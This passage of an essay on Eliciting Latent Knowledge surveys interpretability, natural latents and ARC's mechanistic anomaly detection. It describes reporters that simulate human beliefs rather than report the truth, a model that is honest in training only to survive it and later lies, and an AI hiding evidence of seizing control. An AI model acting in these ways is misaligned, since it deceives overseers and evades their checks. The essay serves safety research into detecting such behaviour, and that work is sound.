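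### A rule that always chose correctly

Researchers therefore need a way to choose among interpretations that all fit. Christiano and colleagues expect them to check whether interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and to judge from an interpretation's structure whether the concept probably comes from the interpretation rather than the network. A builder who trains reporters can use the same two methods, as consistency checks and penalties.

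Suppose someone could write these judgments down as a rule $R$ that gives every interpretation $f$ of a predictor $P$ a score, and that the direct translator always scored highest. One could then train a reporter to maximize the score:

$$f^{*} = \arg\max_f R(f, P)$$

Christiano and colleagues say that a rule for interpreting models would be a plausible solution to ELK if it were good enough for every predictor. People could use it either to train reporters or as a recipe for automated interpretability. If interpretability relies on weaker rules, nobody can be sure that they will still work on a more capable model. So interpretability can't avoid the problem just by doing without a trained reporter.

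This argument works only if the rule is right about every possible interpretation. A researcher who compares five interpretations may do well with a rule that gradient descent could exploit when it searches through millions. The search favors any interpretation the rule wrongly scores highly. So a rule could be useful for careful manual work without solving ELK. But interpretability researchers also search, and they search more widely as they automate their tools. A program that tries many candidate maps and keeps the one with the best test score can exploit a flawed rule just as training can.

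A microscope user might also try to avoid the problem by taking more time. ELK requires a method that needs few resources beyond those used to train the predictor, while scientists might be willing to study one network for years. The extra time helps if only effort is missing. However, Christiano and colleagues already allow the procedure for recognizing a correct translation to be slow. They want to be convinced that a team with enough time could carry it out for any predictor, and they say they don't expect anyone to have the time to run it. Years of study wouldn't help a team that had no way to tell a correct translation from an invented one.

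### Concepts that people don't have yet

So far, the microscope user has been looking for a diamond, a concept people already have. Microscope AI is also supposed to find new concepts, which narrow elicitation deliberately leaves out. Christiano and colleagues are content for the model to attribute events to chance when people can't understand them.

They illustrate this with Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines that nobody knows about. Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10, and the machines make him say 7. The model may answer that he picked 7 at random, because people don't expect a further explanation of such a choice. But suppose a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers the capital of France. When Alice asks him for the capital, the machine makes him say "Paris". The model would be plainly wrong to answer that he said this because he learned it in school.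 People have an ordinary explanation for how Bob knows the capital of France, and the model must not confirm that explanation when it is false.

The miasma example works the same way. Ten people catch the flu at a party, and the model's overseers think only miasma can make so many guests ill at once. The model should say that miasma was present, because the pattern they have noticed has a real cause, although that cause is a virus. If a bioterrorist had got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, the model should say that it wasn't miasma, even if the overseers would have thought it was. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a compelling counterexample, because the idea of miasma is too vague. The model can therefore answer every question about miasma as intended and leave its overseers believing in bad air, so a biologist with a microscope would have learned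 nothing about the virus.

Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. In the meantime, they need the truth about fairly ordinary matters, such as whether everyone is alive and healthy. But this plan relies on a powerful AI acting on people's behalf. Under microscope AI, people make the plans themselves, so they have to understand whatever those plans depend on. If the best treatment for the flu depends on viruses, learning that there was miasma at the party isn't enough.

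Researchers looking for new concepts also lack the evidence that people have in the vault. Nobody can label examples of a virus before having some idea of what a virus is. Researchers would have to find a pattern in the activations, describe it in terms they understand, and judge whether the description fits. But a description can satisfy them because it fits their expectations rather than the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the difficulty of telling faithful explanations from "human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges. A laboratory test may sometimes settle whether a new concept is useful, but otherwise microscope AI has a harder task than ELK and less evidence to work with. Christiano and colleagues considered a more ambitious form of elicitation, in which the model would also warn people of subtle influences on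 their decisions that they couldn't recognize themselves. They thought the approaches in their paper probably couldn't provide it.

### Predictors that learn while they predict

Even a complete and correct account of a predictor's weights might leave out some of the knowledge it uses. If the predictor trains a small model to help with a prediction, as Christiano and colleagues suppose it might, that model exists only while the predictor is working on that input. A researcher who studied the predictor beforehand could learn how it trains such models, but not what a particular one will contain. To learn that, people would have to interpret a new model for every input.

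One could ask a reporter to solve ELK automatically for each small model and use the result in its answers. The intended reporter would do this, but another reporter could score just as well by training an inner human simulator, which answers as a person would. An automated interpretability tool could likewise find either what the small model really represents or whatever interpretation of it people would accept.

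The problem also comes up when a predictor plans its own computation. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that does calculations on a scratchpad and uses an internal model to choose the steps most likely to lead to a good prediction. That internal model may contain latent knowledge, and so may the procedure run on the scratchpad, since that procedure could involve building further models. Someone trying to find this knowledge would have to look in both places.

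In some versions of microscope AI, people first check that the predictor isn't searching for plans of its own, which would rule out some of these cases. But the conclusion that part of the network is not running a search is also an interpretation, and people would need to trust it before relying on anything else they read from the model.

Christiano and colleagues think ELK may still be solvable when learning happens inside the predictor, though they call their thoughts preliminary. They expect ordinary reasoning, such as drawing logical conclusions, to need no special treatment. If solving ELK takes little compute, a predictor that already solves a learning problem for every input might not become much slower by solving ELK each time too. They suggest that people could learn to identify the inner learner and apply ELK to it directly, or that the reporter could supply evidence that its answer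 came from a sound procedure. A good solution might also carry over to the inner models automatically.

### Possible predictors and real ones

The argument applies only if a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. In that case, the interpretations that could express the concept could also produce it when the predictor doesn't contain it, and nobody has written down a rule that is safe for every such predictor. The argument doesn't show that any actual network is like this. A network in which a few neurons track the diamond would be an easy case, even if nobody could prove beforehand that it was one.

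Christiano and colleagues say their method differs from that of interpretability researchers. They seek a worst-case guarantee, whereas interpretability researchers study how today's systems structure their knowledge and try to extend that understanding as models improve. They also acknowledge that some people expect ELK to be easy in practice even for very intelligent systems, perhaps because interpretability will work and severe mismatches between concepts will never come up. They don't try to refute this view, but they don't want safety to depend on it.

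The theorem about complicated maps doesn't rule out this hope either. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model trained. Trained networks therefore differ from random ones in a way that a rule for choosing interpretations might use, but the experiments don't establish how simple a map must be before people can trust it.

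Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. But they also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. A breaker could describe a predictor for which interpretability fails, but only the study of trained networks can show whether developers are likely to build one.

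## The case that mechanistic understanding avoids them

Gradient descent can produce a human simulator because it favors any reporter whose answers match people's labels. A researcher who works out how the predictor makes its forecast isn't trained to match those labels. If human simulators come from training a reporter, people who never train one may avoid the problem.

### Tracing a computation instead of fitting labels

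Olah's team at OpenAI found that many image-recognition networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the results to recognize a dog facing either way. A researcher can check this claim by following the connections between the network's parts, and the claim is no more likely to pass that check if people like the network's answers.

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped that researchers could continue like this until they had turned a whole network into code that people can read, a bit like running a compiler backwards. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas much other interpretability work only approximates what a network does in particular cases. With such code for the vault's predictor, researchers could look for the lines that compute what happens to the diamond.

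Olah's team also had a way to measure progress, called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Success is evidence that tracing can find facts the researcher didn't expect. However, the first researcher always knows the right answer, while nobody knows it in the cases ELK is about.

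Christiano and colleagues share some of the intuition behind this approach. The idea for solving ELK that most excited them in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room at 10 minutes will probably still be there at 11 minutes. If the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two neurons, the direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor links the facts, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. Someone who could trace these reasons might tell the two reporters apart even where their answers agree. But Christiano and colleagues called the idea vague and had no good account of what a "reason" is.

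The main weakness of the argument is that researchers select too. They think of several interpretations, drop those that fail a test, and stop when one satisfies them. Suppose that a false interpretation has a 5% chance of passing a certain test by luck, and that a researcher tries 50 of them independently. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

This effect is called selection pressure. A careful researcher can reduce it by holding some tests back and using them only once, on the final interpretation. That helps against lucky guesses, but not against an interpretation like "a person would think the diamond is there", which passes every test on ordinary vaults because people judge those vaults correctly, and is wrong only where nobody can check.

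Selection by hand is still much weaker than gradient descent. But automated tools search more widely, and a tool scored on how convincing people find its interpretations has the same incentive as a reporter. Olah and his co-authors similarly warned that if developers use interpretability to train the model itself, optimizing it to look right in an interface, it may end up fooling them. So this first argument applies better to a patient researcher than to automated tools, which large models seem to require.

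### Telling the diamond from the belief

Even without fitting a model to labels, a researcher can mistake a feature that represents someone's belief about the diamond for one that represents the diamond itself. The best reply is that the two features have different causes and effects, so the researcher can test a feature by changing it inside the predictor and seeing what happens to the forecast.

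Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing glass copy in the evening. The next morning, a buyer will take the stone off the pedestal in front of the camera and test its hardness. The predictor forecasts footage of a sparkling stone all night, an owner who does nothing, and a failed test in the morning. To get all three right, it needs to track both where the diamond is and what the owner believes. If the researcher changes each of these variables in turn and lets the predictor finish its computation, the forecasts should be as follows, provided the sale goes ahead.

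| Change to the predictor's state | Stone on camera at night | Owner at night | Buyer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Looks real | Does nothing | Fails |
| Set "the diamond is there" to true | Looks real | Does nothing | Passes |
| Set "the owner thinks it is there" to false | Looks real | Calls the police | Fails |

A researcher who doesn't know what a feature means can change it and see whether the model's forecast of the buyer's test or the owner's behavior changes. The researcher then compares any change in the forecast with the change each possible meaning would produce, so nobody has to label this vault correctly.

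The test can work even in an ordinary vault where nothing has happened. Setting either "the diamond is there" or "the owner believes the diamond is there" to false may lead the owner to call the police, but only the first change should empty the pedestal in the predicted footage. The researcher can also check what causes each variable to change. If someone sends the owner a false report of a theft, the owner's belief should change but the diamond should stay.

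This is an advantage over training on labels, which rewards only the right answer. But the researcher can only use the test to choose between meanings they have thought of. A feature that means "the stone will pass the buyer's test" would produce the same forecasts as a feature for the diamond in all three rows of the table. The forecasts would differ only if the copy were good enough to fool the buyer.

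The researcher could imagine a stricter test, such as an X-ray, but a better copy might pass that too. In the extreme case, nothing the camera ever records depends on whether the stone is real. A feature for the diamond and a feature for "nobody will ever find out" then have the same effects on the predicted footage, so the researcher can tell them apart only by their causes. The first depends on whether the thief takes the diamond, and the second on the quality of the copy. To use this difference, the researcher must correctly interpret the features for the thief's actions and for the copy. Those interpretations may be easier to check, since many thefts happen in plain view, but they need checking in the same way.

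The owner's belief can also affect what happens to the diamond. The careful thief from ARC's counterexamples steals only if nobody will find out. If the researcher changes the predictor's state to make the owner suspicious, the predictor may forecast that the thief gives up, in which case the buyer's test passes. The researcher can still tell the two features apart by looking at the owner's behavior, but needs to understand the thief's plan to know what result to expect.

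A more basic limit is that researchers need a candidate variable to change. If the diamond's presence is a complicated function of the whole state, someone first has to propose that function. As described above, Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough map can pass any such test, and that a simple map's effects can come from a different part of the network. Causal tests are most useful when researchers have already found a few plausible features and want to know which is which. They are much less useful for finding the diamond in a network that doesn't represent it compactly.

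### Recognizing a mapping when one sees it

Perhaps people could find the function by studying the predictor, even if they could never have built the predictor themselves. Christiano and colleagues argue this by imagining aliens who hand over the code of our universe, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the simulation into video. People can watch themselves walk and talk on the screen while they examine the simulation step by step.

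Finding the parts that correspond to tables, people and diamonds could then be far quicker than discovering the rules from scratch. Christiano and colleagues write that people's understanding might "click into place".

Scientists who have the trained predictor don't need to repeat its discoveries from scratch. They only need to understand a finished model, which they can run, pause and change as often as they like. This partly answers the worry that gradient descent may learn things more easily than science can. Microscope AI relies on understanding the model being much easier than doing the science without it.

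The right mapping might also be easy to recognize. In an example they call unrealistic, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks. A person can't say which arrangements of quarks are diamonds but knows a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and that they occur in the earth's mantle. These facts may be enough to pick out one kind of arrangement. The person can then check whether that arrangement fits everything else they know about diamonds. If it does, that is evidence for the mapping.

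Christiano and colleagues don't accept this as a solution because they still lack a procedure that would identify the correct mapping for every predictor. The quark idea doesn't provide one, because people must first limit the search to a family of mappings that excludes the human simulator, and it isn't clear that a suitable family exists.

The alien analogy also makes the problem look easier than it is in the vault. If people can point the aliens' renderer wherever they like, they can look inside a locked room and see whether the diamond is there. The vault's predictor predicts only what the camera will show. A mapping could make sense of every picture it produces and still describe what people would believe on seeing those pictures, rather than what is in the vault. The aliens' code also contains the rules of the universe, while a trained predictor may combine shortcuts with separate models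 for different situations. The feeling that a mapping explains everything is good evidence that it is correct only if false mappings don't produce the same feeling.

### Concepts that different minds might share

All of this would be easier if capable models tended to use concepts that people already have or could learn. Olah expected concepts to become crisper as models approached human ability. Part of his evidence was that he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less advanced image classifier.

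Hubinger was more hopeful than Olah about models that are more capable than people. He suspected that the graph showed interpretability getting worse only because it was drawn for a human overseer. With AI assistance, people's understanding might keep up with the models, or at least level off at a high standard. This depends on the assistants honestly reporting what they find in the model, so the ELK problem arises again for the assistants.

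John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions tries to explain why different minds would share concepts. He proposes that the environment makes some ways of summarizing it especially useful, so many kinds of mind come to use them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. The paper also cites the apparent human concepts inside neural networks and the success of methods that merge parts of different networks.

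To turn this into mathematics, they consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Call the person's latent $\Lambda_H$ and the predictor's latent $\Lambda_P$. They ask when the person can be sure that $\Lambda_P$ contains all the information in $\Lambda_H$, whichever latent the predictor uses. The result requires the following:

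- **Agreement.** The person and the predictor assign the same probabilities to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent explains everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known.
- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone is enough to work out $\Lambda_H$.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fair-sized portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion provide no further information about a distant one.

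The proof idea is short. Both observables reveal $\Lambda_H$, so it is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common has to go through $\Lambda_P$. Therefore $\Lambda_P$ determines $\Lambda_H$. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion:

$$H(\Lambda_H \mid \Lambda_P) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the person's latent once the predictor's latent is known. The two $\epsilon$ terms measure how far mediation and redundancy fail. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, with an error of about 0.058 bits. An agent who thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias must therefore be able to recover that answer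 to within about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that under these assumptions only natural latents come with the guarantee. The predictor might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent, since either one trivially explains what the two have in common. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the person's latent must be a function of each observable alone, which means each observable must reveal it.

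An alternative, "stochastic" definition lets a natural latent include irrelevant random noise. It is easier to test on data but gives a less satisfying guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate "deterministic" one of the kind described above, but in the forum version of *Natural Latents* they reported a fatal flaw in the proof. Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, written with the help of language models and checked by a proof-verification program. It allows the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, which later work reduced to 96. At 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, almost as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question can contain. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2.

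In the vault example, let $X_1$ be the camera footage and $X_2$ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If nobody tampers with anything, each shows whether the diamond is there, and its presence explains most of what they have in common. So "the diamond is there" is roughly a natural latent, and a predictor that meets the other conditions must contain that information.

The guarantee is weakest in the cases that matter for ELK. When a plan corrupts the camera, the footage no longer reveals whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails. Agreement may fail too, since a predictor that knows how the camera is corrupted will expect different footage than people who don't. The theorem also can't distinguish the diamond's presence from a person's belief that it is there. In vaults without tampering, the two almost always have the same value, so if one is approximately a natural latent, so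 is the other. A translation that is correct on those vaults could report either one when there is tampering.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the information is present. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, and it holds for a predictor whose latent is just the raw footage. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. They expect many systems to represent natural latents when they exist, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that links the observables and the largest one that doesn't depend on any single observable. But this expectation is an intuition about what training favors, not part of the theorem, so it needs evidence from real networks.

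### Which counterexamples remain

Many of ARC's counterexamples describe a reporter that has learned to pass a test. These counterexamples are much weaker when people trace the computation by hand, because nothing is being trained to pass the test. The others describe a predictor whose knowledge is hard to translate, and that knowledge is just as hard to translate for someone who inspects the predictor directly. The verdicts below assume that people do this work by hand. If a program searches for interpretations that score well, most of the counterexamples marked "escapes" can apply again.

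| Counterexample | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A human simulator fits all the labels on easy cases | Weakens | Causal tests can separate the diamond from the belief, if researchers have found a feature for each |
| Wrong labels favor the simulator | Escapes | Researchers can trust a well-traced computation over a label that disagrees with it |
| A more thorough simulator matches the labels of the person who planned the tampering | Weakens | The predictor has little reason to represent an ideally thorough observer, but researchers could still invent one in a complicated interpretation |
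| Gradient descent learns things that science can't learn on the same budget | Weakens | People can study the finished model instead of repeating its discoveries, but may still fail to understand it |
| The predictor has nothing that simply corresponds to "diamond" | Inherits | There is no obvious variable to test, and natural latents guarantee at most that the information exists |
| Translation is more complex than simulation | Inherits | An interpretation that is more complex than the network can make up the structure it claims to find |
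| Simulation takes less computation than translation | Escapes | Nobody selects interpretations for speed |
| The predictor works out people's beliefs before the facts | Weakens | Interventions don't rely on the order of computation, but beliefs may affect the theft itself |
| The reporter recognizes the correct predictor and simulates a person only then | Escapes | The trick exists only to pass a test with other predictors |
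| The simulator corrects its suspicious correlations | Escapes | No reporter is being trained to hide them |
| The reporter gives random answers, uses a code or scrambles its model of people | Escapes | Each of these pays off only when training rewards it |
| The reporter treats a change to the predictor's state as a coded "what if" | Escapes | Researchers observe how the predictor's own forecast responds, not a reporter's answers |
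| A tiny change in the predictor's state can reverse its meaning | Escapes | Researchers don't need to assume that similar states have similar meanings |
| The predictor acquires a second way of modeling the world | Inherits | A correct interpretation of the first model may miss what the second one knows |
| The predictor trains a smaller model while it works | Inherits | The new model needs an interpretation of its own, for every input |

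## Replacing human understanding with formal explanations

The counterexamples that remain after careful study by hand all describe predictors that people may be unable to understand. Since 2022, ARC has mostly worked toward a method that would still work for every predictor but would no longer require anyone to understand the predictor. A program would find a mathematical explanation of the predictor's behavior, and other programs would use it to check new cases. The explanation could be as long and as hard to understand as the predictor, because nobody would have to read it.

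The approach grew out of a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues to ask why a truthful reporter's answers are consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) asks a similar question about the predictor. In ordinary cases, the predictor forecasts footage in which the diamond stays on its pedestal. The question is what inside the predictor produces that forecast, and whether the same thing produces it under a plan that nobody understands.

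### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

A forecast of a diamond that stays put is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form the right picture, several cameras have to agree from different angles, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. ARC wants to explain this pattern in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, rather than by the fact that training rewarded accurate forecasts. Such an explanation should exist because, once training is over, the weights alone determine how the predictor treats an input. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, while one that simulates physics might forecast the same footage because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

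ARC calls its method mechanistic anomaly detection. It has four steps:

1. People collect cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and in which they are confident that nobody tampered with anything.
2. A program finds an explanation, $\pi$, of why the predictor so often forecasts this appearance in those cases.
3. When a new plan also leads to predicted footage of a diamond, a program checks whether $\pi$ accounts for that forecast too.
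4. If it doesn't, the program flags the plan, and the vault's AI picks another.

The goal here is to detect when the predictor arrives at its forecast in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation of the picture no longer applies, because the light now comes from different atoms. It wouldn't apply even if the fake were an atom-for-atom copy. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if the diamond did keep appearing for the usual reason, people could fairly say that nobody had stolen it.

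This approach avoids some of the problems with reporters. Nobody has to label a case of undetectable tampering, and the predictor doesn't need to contain anything that simply corresponds to "diamond". There is also no obvious way for the human simulator to arise. A person's belief that the diamond is there is usually a result of what the camera shows, so an explanation of the footage shouldn't need to mention that belief. But people still have to supply data they know is almost free of tampering, and somebody has to define "explanation".

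### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants explanations that are weaker than proofs, like the arguments that lead mathematicians to believe a statement long before they can prove it. It doesn't expect anyone to prove that a realistic predictor's weights make it predict that diamonds persist.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to make such arguments precise in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Their starting point is to treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. If $E$ stands for the average value, the default estimate is

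$$E[XY] = E[X] \times E[Y]$$

An argument based on a connection between $X$ and $Y$ may then change the estimate, and a further argument may change it again. A heuristic explanation of a pattern is a set of such arguments that brings the estimate close to what actually happens.

Most mathematicians believe, for example, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime. If the primality of $n$ had nothing to do with that of $n+2$, about one number in $(\ln n)^2$ would start such a pair, which would give infinitely many pairs. Someone might object that $n$ and $n+2$ are either both odd or both even. Accounting for this raises the estimate but doesn't change the conclusion.

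The same reasoning works for sensors. Suppose a camera and a scale under the pedestal each indicate a diamond half the time. If they were unrelated, both would do so in 25% of cases, and they would agree with each other in 50%. But in the predictor's forecasts they agree in 98% of cases, and both indicate a diamond in 49%. To explain this, one can suppose that some variable $D$ in the predictor is "on" half the time, and that each sensor matches $D$ with a probability of 99%. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, then

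$$P(\text{both indicate a diamond}) = 0.5 \times 0.99^2 + 0.5 \times 0.01^2 \approx 49\%$$

The explanation adds a single connection, through $D$, and still treats everything else as independent. No one needs to know that $D$ stands for the diamond.

Now suppose that under a new plan, both sensors will indicate a diamond although $D$ is off. According to the explanation, both sensors would have to err at once, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The explanation accounts for almost none of the forecast, so the program flags the plan.

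In this example, the variable $D$ was already there to find. The Alignment Research Center proposes a harder test in the Game of Life, whose rules mention only single cells. Two sensors watch the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) on a grid, and a model learns to predict both sensors when somebody launches gliders from the edge. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it's because a single glider has traveled from one to the other. (A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so 50 cells take 200 steps.) The method should then flag a case in which two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

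If the readings were unrelated, this delay of 200 steps would be a rare coincidence. To explain why it's common, a program would have to work through the rules until it found a pattern of cells that rebuilds itself slightly further along the diagonal. It would in effect have discovered the glider without being told to look for one. ARC admits that this is an easy case of ELK, since training a classifier on labelled examples would probably be enough. Doing it through an explanation is much harder, and ARC thinks a method that could do it would have a fair chance of working on harder cases.

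### Separating good reasons from bad ones

A realistic predictor may forecast a safe-looking diamond for many reasons, and even carefully prepared data may include a little tampering. An explanation of all the data will then include tampering as one of the reasons the diamond looks safe, and people may not know which part of the explanation describes the tampering.

ARC assumes only that bad reasons account for less than a small share, $\varepsilon$, of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases counts as "plausibly good". Given a new case, the program searches for the plausibly good set that explains it least well, and flags the case if that set fails to explain it.

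Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and consider two possible data sets.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Data with many thieves | Data with few thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| Someone tries and the AI stops them | 9.99% | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the data with many thieves, tampering is the only reason rare enough to leave out, so the program flags tampering but not successful defenses. In the data with few thieves, a plausibly good set can leave out both tampering and successful defenses because the remaining reason covers 99.94% of cases, so the program flags both.

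This is a serious limitation, because people want a capable AI for the situations that the trusted data don't cover. A plan that stops a thief in an unprecedented way looks as suspicious as one that corrupts the camera. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI could still do some things beyond human ability under this restriction, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the same reason as before. But the center also wanted to eliminate the false alarms.

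ARC's proposal uses more than one sensor. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the AI fights off a thief in a new way, the diamond's safety affects both the camera and the scale. Tampering affects both sensors without going through the diamond. So the program could trace the causes of the two readings back to where they first meet. In practice, it would require an explanation to account for each sensor separately in the new case, then look for the one that explains as little as possible of the agreement between them. After a new kind of defense, any such explanation has to include how the defense kept the diamond safe, and the diamond's safety already explains why the sensors agree. After tampering, an explanation can account for each sensor without explaining their agreement. ARC thought this might work for simple explanations, but it put the idea aside until it had a better account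 of what explanations are.

The scheme also depends on how freely the program can divide an explanation into reasons. Picking terms from a sum is fine, but if the program could put the boundary between "good" and "bad" cases anywhere, it could always find a plausibly good reason that covered the new case. This is a version of the problem that a flexible enough interpretation can fit anything, and ARC doesn't yet have a rule that prevents it for explanations in general.

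ARC hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would also catch a model that forecasts honestly during training only to survive it, and later lies to achieve its goals. The lie would use the same parts of the model in a new way. Whether this counts as a new reason for the model's output depends on how broadly the original reason is described, since "it says whatever helps its plans" covers both the honest forecasts and the lie.

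Other researchers have tried a looser version of the method. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) looks for signals inside a language model that a case is unusual, without trying to explain the model completely. It tested detectors on "quirky" models, which are trained to behave differently in particular contexts, and concluded that such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones. The stricter version remains untested on models of this kind, because nobody has a program that can find the explanations it needs.

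### Whether a program can find the explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its plan into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a new case fits. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible. Elsewhere, ARC describes the task as a fairly unambitious goal for interpretability, because failure would be a problem for interpretability in general. The goal is unambitious in one respect, since people don't have to understand the explanation. But the explanation has to be complete enough for a program to rely on in cases that no person can check, and researchers who trace circuits by hand rarely attempt that.

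The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he describes the agenda's central assumption, the no-coincidence principle, as the claim that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. He finds the principle dubious but possible. Another obstacle would remain even if it were true. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without ever creating a formal language for them, and he thinks creating one would be revolutionary.

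He worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. When GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The reasons lie in American politics, and the network has only absorbed the result. An explanation of GPT-2 must therefore take some facts as given. But a program might also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and the explanation would then miss what ARC wants to find.

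ARC's plan at the time was to give the program a limited budget and have it explain the most important and most easily explained things first. With luck, it would reach anything dangerous before the budget ran out. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define "important" well enough. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that gets credit for deeper explanations might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory. It would then be explaining things the model doesn't know, and there is no limit to the resources this could take.

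Another difficulty he raises is that people explain much of the world by saying that somebody competent wants something to happen. A shopper expects food on the shelves because the store employs people to put it there. A program that could reason like this might attribute the vault footage to a competent AI that wants the cameras to show a diamond. That explanation is true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. But banning such explanations entirely would make it very hard to explain anything in a world full of people and AI systems.

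In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC says its position has changed on several of these points. In 2025, ARC thought it might have to treat even a fact like "a queen is worth nine pawns" as given. Now it aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, a program should be able to work out how much less often a chess model wins against a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of compute. Only facts that the model has learned from real-world data still count as given, and the program should prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact that a particular huge model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, so the program should try to derive it from simpler facts.

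ARC also no longer expects to choose which behaviors to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of about the same size that helps answer any typical question about the network. Another program would use the explanation to produce estimates, and would get finer details right with more computing time.

This clearly answers the worry about a limited budget, but the goal is much more ambitious. ARC acknowledges that the approach shifts the difficulty to the earlier steps. ARC also still has to decide which facts about the real world to learn, and it has put less work into that. It says only that it can't promise that an AI built by another AI to guard the vault will be safe.

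### Beating random sampling

For several years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no good way to judge its explanations. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. Random sampling is the usual way to learn how often a network does something: run the network on many random inputs and count. This is reliable but slow, and it's nearly useless for rare events, because a failure that occurs once in a billion runs will probably not show up in a million.

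ARC conjectures that a method that works from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

This test has an advantage over asking people whether an explanation convinces them, because a program that searches for convincing explanations may find false ones, while one that searches for accurate estimates has to match what the network does. But the test covers only things that somebody could in principle observe. In a discussion under *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), ARC suggests estimating the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. That probability should jump when a model tries to seize control, unless the model can also hide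 the evidence from investigators. ARC concedes in the reply that it would eventually have to refer to the causes of observations, not just the observations. The original ELK problem remains for a theft that leaves no trace.

The main result so far is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks made of successive layers of units. The method, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doesn't run the network at all, and for wide networks (those with many units in each layer) its estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. It uses a technique called cumulant propagation to pass an approximate probability distribution through the layers, keeping track of averages and certain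 correlations and treating the rest as absent. ARC notes that the technique goes back to the 2022 work on the presumption of independence.

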